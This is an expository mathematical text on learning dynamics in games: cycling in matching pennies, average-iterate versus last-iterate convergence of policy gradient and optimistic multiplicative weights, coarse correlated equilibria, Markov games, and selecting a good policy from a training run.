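In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If $p$ and $q$ are the players' probabilities of showing heads, then $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$ run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). Player 1's expected payoff is $V = xy$, and player 2's is $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where both players randomise evenly.

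Player 1 can earn at most $|y|$ against player 2's current strategy, and player 2 can hold player 1 to $-|x|$. The duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' possible gains, is therefore $|x|+|y|$.

As the step size of projected gradient shrinks, the updates approach

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2x.$$

The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $4xy - 4xy = 0$, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Suppose they start at $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$. Player 1 shows heads too often, so player 2 shifts towards tails. Player 1 then shifts towards tails too, player 2 shifts back towards heads, and after $\pi$ units of time both return to their starting probabilities.

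Along this circle, the duality gap oscillates between 0.5 and 0.71 and averages about 0.64. The Nash gap, the larger of the two gains, oscillates between 0.34 and 0.55 and averages about 0.475. These averages do not shrink with more turns around the circle.

The averaged strategies behave quite differently. At time $t$ they are

$$\bar x = \frac{\sin 2t}{4t}, \qquad \bar y = -\frac{1-\cos 2t}{4t},$$

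and both go to zero, which is the equilibrium.

| Turns completed | Average of the duality gaps | Duality gap of the averaged strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 10.5 | 0.64 | 0.015 |

Natural policy gradient circles too. In continuous time it becomes the replicator dynamic, which keeps the product of $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ constant in matching pennies, whereas in the matching game it kept their ratio constant. The agents in the matching game could settle on one action because a constant ratio lets both factors go to zero together. With a constant product, neither factor can go to zero, so neither player can settle on a single action.

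Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the strategy that maximises expected total payoff minus a penalty. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a penalty on squared length gives a form of projected gradient. They prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, then almost every path in continuous time is recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

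The proof tracks the differences between each player's running totals, which determine that player's strategy. A player's totals change at a rate that depends on the opponent's strategy but not on the player's own totals. The motion therefore preserves volume, so a region of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. Because the game is zero-sum, a measure of distance from the equilibrium also stays constant. For multiplicative weights, this measure is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the players' equilibrium strategies to their current ones. The constant distance keeps the differences bounded, and by a theorem of Poincaré, almost every path of a bounded, volume-preserving system is recurrent.

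The result also holds when the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who meet in pairwise zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and then keep moving among the rest. Such play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

### Finite steps spiral outward

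Real learners take finite steps, which in matching pennies lead away from the equilibrium. A simultaneous step of projected gradient with step size $\eta$ changes $x$ to $x+2\eta y$ and $y$ to $y-2\eta x$, so the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

$$(x+2\eta y)^2+(y-2\eta x)^2 = (1+4\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, it grows by 4% per step. From the same starting point, player 2's probability of heads reaches zero at step 39.

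Natural policy gradient also moves outward, at any step size. Let $L$ and $M$ be the two players' log-odds of showing heads. One step adds $2\eta y$ to $L$ and subtracts $2\eta x$ from $M$. The sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium is

$$D = \ln\cosh\frac L2 + \ln\cosh\frac M2,$$

whose slopes with respect to $L$ and $M$ are $x/2$ and $y/2$. The function $\ln\cosh$ is convex and so lies above its tangent lines. The new value of $D$ is therefore at least

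$$D + \frac x2\,(2\eta y) - \frac y2\,(2\eta x) = D,$$

and it is strictly larger unless the players are exactly at the equilibrium. In continuous time the tangent-line terms are all there is, so $D$ stays constant. With finite steps, the curvature pushes the players out.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove the general version for zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. They show that the divergence from equilibrium never decreases, so play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where players abandon some of their actions. Earlier analyses had given an upper bound on how fast the divergence can grow. Bailey and Piliouras's result also holds for different and even decreasing step sizes, and for other follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant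 Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proves that the discrete algorithm converges to the boundary with any constant step size, although some researchers had expected it to be recurrent like the continuous one.

The averaged strategies can still converge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient learning with a fixed step size in two-by-two zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. Each player chooses a strategy by projecting the running total of payoffs, rather than the last strategy plus one step. After finitely many steps, at least one player is always using a single action. The running totals keep spiralling outward, and each loop takes longer than the one before. In $T$ steps the players complete on the order of $\sqrt T$ loops, and their strategies change during only a bounded number of steps in each loop.

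In matching pennies, each player shows one side of the coin with certainty in all but about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ steps. At each of these steps, one player loses and could gain 2 by switching sides, so the averaged gap tends to 2, the largest value possible in this game. Yet Bailey and Piliouras prove that the averaged strategies converge to the exact equilibrium, because each player's ordinary regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$.

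### Why low regret is enough in a zero-sum matrix game

The link between regret and equilibrium takes only a few lines to prove. Let $V(x,y)$ be player 1's expected payoff in a zero-sum game with one state, where $x$ and $y$ are now the players' full vectors of action probabilities. The players use $x^1,\dots,x^K$ and $y^1,\dots,y^K$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Their ordinary regrets per round are

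$$R_1 = \max_{x}\frac1K\sum_k V(x,y^k) - \frac1K\sum_k V(x^k,y^k),$$

$$R_2 = \frac1K\sum_k V(x^k,y^k) - \min_{y}\frac1K\sum_k V(x^k,y).$$

The payoffs the players actually received appear once with each sign, because the game is zero-sum. Adding the two lines removes them:

$$R_1+R_2 = \max_{x}\frac1K\sum_k V(x,y^k) - \min_{y}\frac1K\sum_k V(x^k,y).$$

Linearity comes in at the next step. The payoff $V(x,y)$ is linear in $y$ for fixed $x$, so the average of $V(x,y^k)$ over the run equals $V(x,\bar y)$. It is also linear in $x$ for fixed $y$, so the average of $V(x^k,y)$ equals $V(\bar x,y)$. Hence

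$$R_1+R_2 = \max_x V(x,\bar y)-\min_y V(\bar x,y),$$

and the right-hand side is the duality gap of the averaged strategies. If each player's regret is at most $\epsilon$, neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by leaving the averaged pair. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, use the same identity to show that the duality gap vanishes for players who continuously best-respond to each other's past average.

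The argument also works if $V$ is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$ rather than exactly linear. The last equation then becomes an inequality in the required direction, and the sum of the regrets still bounds the gap. Without some such property, the average of the payoffs gives no bound on the payoff of an average strategy.

The gap of the averaged strategies thus depends on the players' ordinary regrets, and each player's ordinary regret is at most its averaged gap. In a zero-sum matrix game, the duality gap of the averaged strategies is therefore at most the average of the duality gaps. It can be much smaller, as in matching pennies.

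Low ordinary regret is also much easier to guarantee than a small averaged gap, because a player can achieve it whatever the opponent does. In continuous time, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that a follow-the-regularised-leader player's regret per unit of time is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time. In discrete time, a player who knows the length of the run can choose a step size that gives regret of order $1/\sqrt K$. This bound is the source of the $1/\sqrt K$ rate in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) for the averaged policies of natural policy gradient in zero-sum matrix games. With an arbitrary fixed step size, the general theory guarantees only an error proportional to the step size, but Bailey and Piliouras show that the error vanishes in two-by-two games.

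### When averaging the policies makes things worse

Outside zero-sum games, averaging equilibrium policies can produce policies that are not an equilibrium. Suppose two agents choose between A and B, and each earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, so if a run spends half its steps at each, the gap averaged over the run is zero. But averaging each agent's policy over the run gives one that plays A and B with probability one half each. Under these averaged policies, each agent earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75 but could earn 1 by always playing B, so their gap is 0.25.

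The agents' regret in this run is negative because they earned 1.5 per round on average, while the best fixed action, B, would have earned 1. The regret proof fails because it requires the payoffs received to cancel. Here both agents received the same payoffs, so they add instead of cancelling. The averaged policies also cannot reproduce these payoffs, because the agents always matched during the run, while two agents who randomise independently match only half the time.

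In games with several states, the average of two optimal policies can be suboptimal, even with a single agent. Suppose an agent starts in state 1, where it can stop and earn 1 or continue to state 2. In state 2, it earns 1 from a good action and nothing from a bad one. Rewards are not discounted. One optimal policy is to continue and take the good action. Another is to stop in state 1 and choose the bad action in state 2, which the agent never reaches. Both earn 1. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that stops half the time and, when it continues, takes the good action half the time. This policy earns 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

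The agent never took the bad action under either policy, but averaging the policies gives that action a weight of one half because the average ignores how often each policy visits state 2. Making every state a possible starting state does not solve the problem. If play starts in state 2 one time in a hundred, the average of the two policies' gaps is 0.005, but the gap of the averaged policy is still about 0.25.

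Nonlinearity can arise even with one state if the agents' actions affect how long the game lasts. Daskalakis and colleagues use an example from von Neumann, the ratio game, in which each round has a reward and a probability that play stops:

$$V(x,y) = \frac{x^{\top}Ry}{x^{\top}Sy}.$$

The matrix $R$ holds the rewards and $S$ the stopping probabilities. Suppose that a player's two actions both give a reward of 1 per round, but the first always ends the game and the second ends it with probability 0.1. Always playing the first has a value of 1 and always playing the second has a value of 10, so the average is 5.5. A policy that randomises evenly between them in every round ends the game with probability 0.55 each round, so its value is only about 1.8.

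A single agent can avoid the problem by averaging how often it takes each action in each state instead of averaging its policies, because its value is linear in those frequencies. In the two-state example, the averaged frequencies correspond to continuing half the time and always taking the good action, which earns 1. With several agents, however, the frequencies usually depend on everyone's policies. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, point out that the approach still works when a single player controls all the transitions. That player can learn over the frequencies, and once they are fixed, every other player's value is linear in its own policy.

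Players can also restore linearity by storing every policy from the run, each drawing one at random before an episode and following it to the end. The expected value is linear in the probabilities of the draw, so the regret proof applies again to a zero-sum game. But each player must have low regret against every fixed policy, and Farina and colleagues cite several general settings where achieving this is computationally intractable. The resulting behaviour also depends on more than the current state, because the draw at the start still affects what a player does late in the episode.

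Cen and Chi note that neural networks make averaging impractical for a different reason. A network's action probabilities are not linear in its weights, so averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their policies. Averaging the probabilities would mean keeping every network from the run and evaluating all of them at each decision. This is one reason researchers are interested in optimistic and regularised updates, which can stop the rotation and make the latest policy usable.

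### Independent policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games

Because averaging the policies is unreliable in Markov games, Daskalakis and colleagues bound an average of gaps, but only for one of the two players. Both players run projected policy gradient on sampled episodes and mix a little uniform randomness into their policies to keep exploring. One player must learn much more slowly than the other: for a target accuracy $\epsilon$, the step sizes are of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\epsilon^{6}$ for the fast one. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the slow player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller.

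Let the slow player be the one who minimises $V$. Its policies over $N$ episodes are $x^1,\dots,x^N$, and $V^*$ is the value of the game at equilibrium. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_y V_\rho(x^i,y)\Big]-V^* \le \epsilon$$

after a number of episodes that is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, the number of states and actions, a mismatch coefficient and the inverse of the smallest stopping probability. The mismatch coefficient here only has to be finite when one player best-responds to the other. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game where it is finite although the same ratio, taken over all pairs of policies, is infinite.

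For any pair of policies, the duality gap splits into a part for each player:

$$\big[\max_{y'} V_\rho(x,y')-V^*\big]+\big[V^*-\min_{x'}V_\rho(x',y)\big].$$

The theorem bounds the average of the left bracket, which is how far the strongest opponent could push the slow player's payoff below its equilibrium value. It does not bound the right bracket. The fast player learns to exploit the slow player's current policy, and the policy it learns may itself be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, suppose the slow player shows heads with probability 0.51 and the fast player responds by always showing the more profitable side. The slow player's part of the gap is 0.02 and the fast player's is 1. The averaged duality gap can therefore remain large even though the theorem holds.

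The proof resembles the argument for potential games, with the slow player's worst-case loss, $\max_y V_\rho(x,y)$, in place of the potential. Because the fast player stays close to a best response, the slow player's gradient steps tend to reduce this loss. The loss can have kinks where the best response changes, so Daskalakis and colleagues bound the average size of the gradient of a smoothed version. As in single-agent learning, a policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal against a fixed opponent, so the bound on gradients implies a bound on the slow player's loss.

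To obtain good policies for both players, one can run the algorithm again with the roles swapped, which doubles the amount of training. The players must agree in advance on who is slow, so they are not fully independent. But the theorem implies that most of the slow player's individual policies are good, because that player's loss is small on average over the run. Equal step sizes cannot guarantee this even in matrix games, where every iterate can stay a constant distance from equilibrium.

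### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In general-sum games, where the agents' interests are neither opposed nor aligned, low regret still has a meaning. It concerns the agents' joint play rather than their separate averaged policies. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over joint actions in a one-state game. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every fixed action $b$,

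$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,r_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \mu(a)\,r_i(b,a_{-i}).$$

If a mediator draws a joint action from $\mu$ and tells each agent its part, the condition is that no agent would do better, on average, by committing to a single action before the draw. Correlated equilibrium is stricter, requiring that no agent would do better, on average, by deviating even after learning its own part.

Let $\mu$ be the time-averaged joint play, in which each joint action has its average probability over the run. The most that agent $i$ could gain by committing to one action is exactly its ordinary regret per round. If this regret vanishes for every agent, $\mu$ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in any game. In the coordination game, for instance, play that is half the time at A and half at B is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging the policies separately loses the correlation between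 the agents' actions. In two-player zero-sum games that loss doesn't matter, because the regret proof shows that the two players' separate averages are an equilibrium.

Outside such special classes, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be far from how sensible agents would play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that one can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions for which some alternative is better whatever the others do. In a variation on the matching game, two agents each pick the number 1 or 2 and earn 1 if the numbers match. Each number also comes in a "plus" version that pays its user an extra 0.1 whatever the other agent does, so the plain versions are strictly dominated. Suppose both agents play plain 1 half the time and plain 2 the other half, always matching, so each earns 1 per round. An agent that committed to one of the plus versions would match only half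 the time and earn 0.6 on average. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although each agent could gain 0.1 in every round by switching to the plus version of its current number.

The set of coarse correlated equilibria is often large, and Viossat and Zapechelnyuk stress that average play can converge to the set without settling at a particular point in it. If it does settle, that point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) survey pricing and bidding algorithms and give similar reasons for focusing on Nash equilibria.

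Some natural learning rules don't achieve even this much. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a game in which two players earn something only if their actions match, but disagree about which match is better. Each earns $\sqrt2$ from the match they prefer and 1 from the other. Both use fictitious play, choosing in each round a best response to the other's average past play. If they start by mismatching, they always switch at the same moment, so they mismatch forever and earn nothing. A fixed action would have earned each of them at least 0.58 per round. The continuous-time version of the same rule has vanishing regret.

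*On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the actual sequence of policies in Markov games and contrasts this with the time-averaged guarantees of an algorithm called V-learning. V-learning's averaged play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ in $n$ episodes, and in zero-sum games its time-averaged policy approaches a Nash equilibrium at the same rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that the number of samples V-learning needs grows with the largest number of actions of any one agent, not with the number of joint actions. The policies it produces are correlated and depend on the history of play, unlike the state-by-state policies that gradient learners use.

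The problem becomes much harder if the correlated policy must depend only on the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that computing even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard with two players and a discount factor of one half. This makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general one-state game. The proof uses turn-based games, where the coarse correlated equilibria coincide with the Nash equilibria.

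Farina and colleagues show that the difficulty remains when one player controls all the transitions, even though the two kinds of equilibrium no longer coincide. In these games, players can achieve low regret efficiently, and their time-averaged play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in a looser sense. Before the game, a shared random draw selects one stored policy for each player, which that player follows throughout. Each stored policy depends only on the current state, but the mixture does not, because the initial draw links the players' actions across different states and across visits to the same state.

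## What does a small average say about the final policies?

Most theorems for Markov potential games bound the average Nash gap over a run, but after learning, the agents play a single joint policy, usually the last one. A small average guarantees that the run contains policies with a small gap, but it doesn't determine where in the run they occur, and the last policy can be among the worst.

### Last, random and best iterates

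*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. An iterate is the joint policy that the agents hold at one step of learning. Let $g_0,\dots,g_{K-1}$ be the gaps of the iterates in a run of $K$ steps, and let $f(K)$ be a bound that shrinks to zero as $K$ grows.

$$\text{last: } g_{K-1}\le f(K),\qquad \text{random: } \frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\le f(K),\qquad \text{best: } \min_{k<K}\, g_k\le f(K).$$

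The middle expression is the averaged gap, which equals the expected gap of an iterate drawn uniformly from the run, so a bound on it is a random-iterate guarantee. It is also a best-iterate guarantee, since the smallest of several numbers is at most their average. A last-iterate bound that holds for every $K$ is the strongest of the three because it covers every step of the run. For instance, if $g_k \le c/\sqrt{k+1}$ at every step, the average is at most $2c/\sqrt K$.

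Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prefer last-iterate guarantees because the last iterate reflects the decisions learners actually make. The usual wording of results can make it unclear whether a theorem covers the last iterate or only an average. Barakat and colleagues write that their algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in order $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations, and Sun and colleagues write that theirs reaches one within order $1/\epsilon$ iterations. Both proofs bound an average, so they show that some policy in a run of that length is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, but not that the final one is. Ding and colleagues make this explicit by defining their target policy as the one with the smallest gap in the run.

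A small average limits how many iterates can have a large gap. Write $\bar g$ for the averaged gap. If a fraction $1/m$ or more of the iterates had gaps above $m\bar g$, those iterates alone would push the average above $\bar g$. A uniformly drawn iterate therefore has a gap above $m\bar g$ with probability less than $1/m$. For a single draw, this guarantees only a gap of at most $20\bar g$ with 95% confidence. If the gaps can be measured, a better method is to draw several iterates and keep the one with the smallest gap. Each draw has less than an even chance of exceeding $2\bar g$, so the probability that seven independent draws all exceed it is below 1 in 128.

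The agents have to share one randomly drawn step number. In the earlier game, where it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose A or for both to choose B, a run that spends half its steps at each equilibrium has a gap of zero throughout. But if each agent draws its own step number, half the time one plays A and the other plays B. They then earn nothing, and the agent playing A could earn 2 by switching.

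The average gap $\bar g$ guarantees only that the last iterate's gap satisfies $g_{K-1}\le K\bar g$, because the last gap could make up the whole sum. This bound is a constant if the average is of order $1/K$, and it grows like $\sqrt K$ if the average is of order $1/\sqrt K$.

When agents estimate their gradients from samples, the averaged gap also varies by chance from run to run. Ding and colleagues bound its expected value over runs, so an unlucky run can have a much larger average. Etesami bounds the average with high probability, so the counting argument applies to nearly every run. But that bound also contains terms that don't shrink with more learning. If they leave the average at 0.05, half the iterates could have a gap of 0.1 however long the agents learn.

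### When the gaps have a finite sum

Some averaged bounds come from a stronger fact, that the gaps add up to at most some constant $C$ however long the run. Sun and colleagues' theorem for one-state games has this form if the reward difference $\delta$ between each agent's best and second-best actions stays above a fixed positive number. For any $\epsilon > 0$, at most $C/\epsilon$ iterates can then have a gap above $\epsilon$, so the gap tends to zero. Any run of more than $C/\epsilon$ consecutive iterates must also include one with a gap of at most $\epsilon$. If instead the squared gaps add up to at most $C$, as in the proofs of the $1/\sqrt K$ rate with exact gradients and a constant step size, the same results hold with $C/\epsilon^2$ in place of $C/\epsilon$.

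In the matching game, where two agents earn 1 for choosing the same action, the gaps in the run from $p=0.51$ add up to 2.03, so at most 20 of them can exceed 0.1. Eight do, at steps 17 to 24. The theorem's constant for this run was 557, which would give a limit of 5,570 instead of 20.

Many bounds for sample-based learning do not imply that the Nash gaps have a finite sum. The bound of Dong and colleagues allows the gaps over $T$ iterates to add up to order $T^{4/5}$. Ignoring constants, a billion of the first ten billion iterates could then have gaps above 0.1. The number of such iterates may keep growing forever, even though their share of all iterates shrinks.

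Even a finite sum does not determine when the bad iterates occur. They could come at the start, or after a million good ones. To find a step after which every gap stays small, one needs some control over how the gap changes from step to step. In the simplest case, the gap never rises. The last of the first $K$ gaps is then the smallest, so $K$ times it is at most the sum, and $g_{K-1}\le C/K$. The same sum would therefore bound the final gap for a single learner, whose gap falls at every step.

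Davis and Yin (2014), in *Convergence rate analysis of several splitting schemes*, prove this for a broad class of optimisation algorithms, along with two refinements. First, the last gap shrinks faster than $1/K$, because the gaps in the second half of the run are all at least as large as the last one, and their sum tends to zero when the series converges. Second, without monotonicity, both results still hold for the best iterate so far, because the running minimum never rises.

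Their other refinement lets the sequence rise a little. If $g_{k+1}\le g_k+e_k$, where $e_k\ge 0$ is the allowed rise at step $k$, then

$$g_{K-1}\;\le\;\frac1K\Big(\sum_k g_k+\sum_k (k+1)\,e_k\Big).$$

The last-iterate bound weights each rise in the gap in proportion to how late it happens. In the matching game, if both agents start with $p = 0.5+10^{-6}$, the gap rises to about 0.125 at step 77. The gaps add up to 2.08, but the weighted rises add up to about 8.5, so the last-iterate bound is about $10.5/K$, five times the bound on the average. If the agents start closer to one half, the rise comes later and the constant 10.5 grows, while the sum of the gaps stays the same.

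### A separation in the matching game

A uniform $1/K$ bound on the average does not imply any uniform bound on the last iterate, as the matching game shows. Let both agents start with the same probability $p_0 > 1/2$ of action 1 and run natural policy gradient with step size $\eta = 1/(2\sqrt2)$. When both play action 1 with probability $p$, the gap is $(2p-1)(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $1/8$ at $p = 3/4$.

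The bound on the average uses $\ln p$ as a measure of progress. One step raises the log-odds of action 1 by $d=\eta(2p-1)$, which gives

$$\ln p_{k+1}-\ln p_k \;=\; -\ln\!\big(1-(1-p_k)(1-e^{-d})\big)\;\ge\;(1-p_k)(1-e^{-d}).$$

Since $d\le\eta$, we have $d\le 1.19\,(1-e^{-d})$. The right-hand side is therefore at least $(1-p_k)\,d/1.19=\eta g_k/1.19$. Because $\ln p$ can rise by at most $\ln 2$ over the whole run, the gaps add up to at most $1.19\ln 2/\eta\approx 2.33$ from any such start. Direct computation shows that the sum is at most about 2.08, so the averaged gap is below $2.1/K$.

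No function of $K$ that tends to zero can bound the last iterate's gap for all starts, although the gap does tend to zero from each single start. The update is continuous and strictly increasing in $p$, and it maps the interval between one half and 1 onto itself, so it has an inverse there. For any $K$, applying the inverse $K$ times to $3/4$ gives a start above one half from which the gap at step $K$ is exactly $1/8$.

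The average itself can mislead while a run is under way. With $p_0=0.5+10^{-6}$, the run goes as follows:

| Steps $K$ | Gap at step $K$ | Average of the first $K$ gaps | Smallest of the first $K$ gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 77 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.000001 |
| 87 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.000001 |
| 200 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.010 | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

The average rises whenever the current gap is above it, so a rising average understates the current gap. Here the average grows more than 200-fold between steps 40 and 87 while staying within the bound of $2.1/K$. By step 200 it overstates the current gap, because the agents are almost exactly at an equilibrium but the average still includes the earlier gaps.

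Starts this close to one half are rare if $p_0$ is drawn at random. Each extra step of delay requires a start about 15% closer, so the probability of a peak after step $K$ shrinks exponentially in $K$. If a computer stores the probabilities in double precision, the peak cannot come much later than step 220, because double precision cannot represent a start close enough to one half to delay it further.

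The final gap can also be large when the agents always start from uniform policies. Suppose they earn $1+a$ for matching on action 1, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The same argument with $\ln p$ bounds the averaged gap by $2.8/K$ for every such $a$. But when $a$ is tiny, $p$ moves away from $1/2$ very slowly, and for every $K \ge 5$ there is an $a$ for which $p=3/4$ at step $K$, where the gap is more than $1/8$. In this example the start and the algorithm are fixed and only the game varies, which is how theorists usually compare algorithms.

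### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper separation for optimistic multiplicative weights, a widely used algorithm in two-player zero-sum games. Each player adds up the past losses of every action, counts the most recent loss twice as a forecast of the next one, and gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(-\eta\times\text{total})$. Both players start from uniform strategies. Plain multiplicative weights spirals away from a fully mixed equilibrium, but the optimistic version eventually converges to one.

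The speed depends on the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) constructs a family of games with a small parameter $\delta$, which here describes the game rather than an agent's reward difference. The table gives the row player's loss, which is the column player's gain.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
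| Row plays 1 | $0.5+\delta$ | 0.5 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses action 1 with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, which is close to 1, and the column player chooses it with probability slightly below one half. Let $x$ and $y$ be these two probabilities during learning. The column player's expected payoff from action 1 minus that from action 2 is $(1+\delta)x-1$. This difference can be far below zero but is never more than $\delta$, so the column player can learn to avoid action 1 quickly but can return to it only slowly.

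Learning goes through three stages.

1. The column player moves towards action 2, which makes action 1 better for the row player. After order $\log(1/\delta)$ rounds, $x$ reaches its equilibrium value. By then $y$ is well below one half.
2. Action 1 is now the better action for the column player too, but by at most $\delta$ per round. It takes at least order $1/\delta$ rounds, and at most order $\log(1/\delta)/\delta$, for $y$ to climb back to about one half. During all this time the row player keeps adding to the evidence that action 1 is better.
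3. Once $y$ passes its equilibrium value, the row player should shift towards action 2. Its accumulated totals favour action 1 so strongly that it takes order $1/\delta$ rounds to cancel them, and $y$ keeps rising in the meantime.

The duality gap is at most about $1.5\delta$ throughout the second stage and then becomes large. With $\delta=0.01$, $x$ near 1 and $y=0.75$, the row player could lower its loss from 0.5075 to 0.25 by switching to its other action, and the duality gap is 0.26. In a simulation with this $\delta$, Cai and colleagues (2024) saw $x$ come within $e^{-50}$ of 1 and needed 1,000 digits of precision to compute the run. They attribute the problem to the fact that the algorithm continues to give weight to old losses. An optimistic gradient method that adapts faster avoids it.

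For any large number of rounds $T$, some $\delta$ of order $1/T$ leaves the gap above a fixed constant at about round $T$. So no last-iterate rate holds uniformly across all games of a given size with rewards in the same range. The 2024 paper left open whether the best iterate does better.

A lower bound on the averaged gap requires many bad iterates, not just one. Cai and colleagues (2025) show that the third stage contains a block of order $1/\delta$ consecutive rounds with a large gap, and that this block begins after at most order $\log(1/\delta)/\delta$ rounds. By the end of the block, these bad rounds make up at least order $1/\log(1/\delta)$ of the run so far. The averaged gap after $T$ rounds can therefore be as large as order $1/\log T$. Ignoring constants, some game keeps it above 0.05 for $e^{20}$ rounds, or nearly 500 million. If the players use a penalty on squared length instead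 of entropy, the averaged gap has no uniform rate.

The best iterate still has a uniform polynomial rate, at least in two-by-two games whose equilibrium uses every action. The lower bound rules out the usual way of proving such a rate, which is to bound the average, so Cai and colleagues (2025) combine two arguments. Let $\delta$ now be the smallest probability in the equilibrium. The first argument follows the opening rounds and finds an iterate with a gap of at most $2\delta$. The second bounds the averaged gap by order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$. It divides the run into $M$ blocks and compares play in each block with one fixed strategy pair. The players' combined regret within a block is at most order $1/\delta$, and the drift of their strategies adds order $T^{3/2}/M$ over the whole run, so the best choice of $M$ gives a total of order $T^{3/4}\delta^{-1/2}$. Because the first bound increases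 with $\delta$ and the second decreases, the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $\delta=T^{-1/6}$. The best gap is therefore at most of order $T^{-1/6}$ in every game of this class.

The table compares these rates with the one for the averaged strategies, for two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium.

| Quantity | Uniform over games | For a game with smallest probability $\delta$ |
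|---|---|---|
| Gap of the averaged strategies | At most order $T^{-1}$ | The same |
| Best iterate | At most order $T^{-1/6}$ | At most order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$ |
| Random iterate (averaged gap) | No better than order $1/\log T$ | At most order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$ |
| Last iterate | None | Exponential, on a time scale of order $e^{1/\delta}$ |

The rates in the last column hold in every game, but their constants depend on the game and can be arbitrarily bad. At $\delta=0.01$, again ignoring constants, the bound on the random iterate reaches 0.1 only after 100 million rounds. The exponential bound on the last iterate starts to help only after about $e^{100}$ rounds, or $10^{43}$. Both are upper bounds, so actual learning may be much faster.

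The delay in the zero-sum game requires much less extreme conditions than in the matching game. To delay the peak to step 1,000 in the matching game, the players must start within about $10^{-71}$ of one half. In the zero-sum game, they start from uniform strategies as usual, and $\delta$ only has to be small in proportion to $1/T$.

### Choosing a policy from the run

A best-iterate guarantee is useful only if you can find the best iterate. Under Ding and colleagues' definition, this means storing every joint policy and computing every agent's best response to each one. In the eight-agent facility game, a joint policy consists of 64 probabilities. In the earlier example, an averaged gap of 1 was guaranteed for a game of that size after 9 million steps, and storing the joint policy from every step would mean storing 576 million probabilities.

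Computing the best responses is the larger burden. In a one-state game, each agent can compute its gap directly from its expected rewards by subtracting the average reward from the best one. With several states, an agent must solve a single-agent learning problem while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, use $4/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps of natural policy gradient to bring one agent within $\epsilon/2$ of its best-response value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, this is 40,000 steps per agent and 320,000 for all eight. Checking all 9 million policies would take about 3 trillion steps.

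Seven randomly drawn policies would take only 2.2 million. With probability above 127/128, at least one of them has a gap of at most 2. Each estimate is within 0.5 of the true gap, so the policy with the smallest estimate then has a gap of at most 2.5. Someone who chooses the seven step numbers before the run needs to store only those seven policies.

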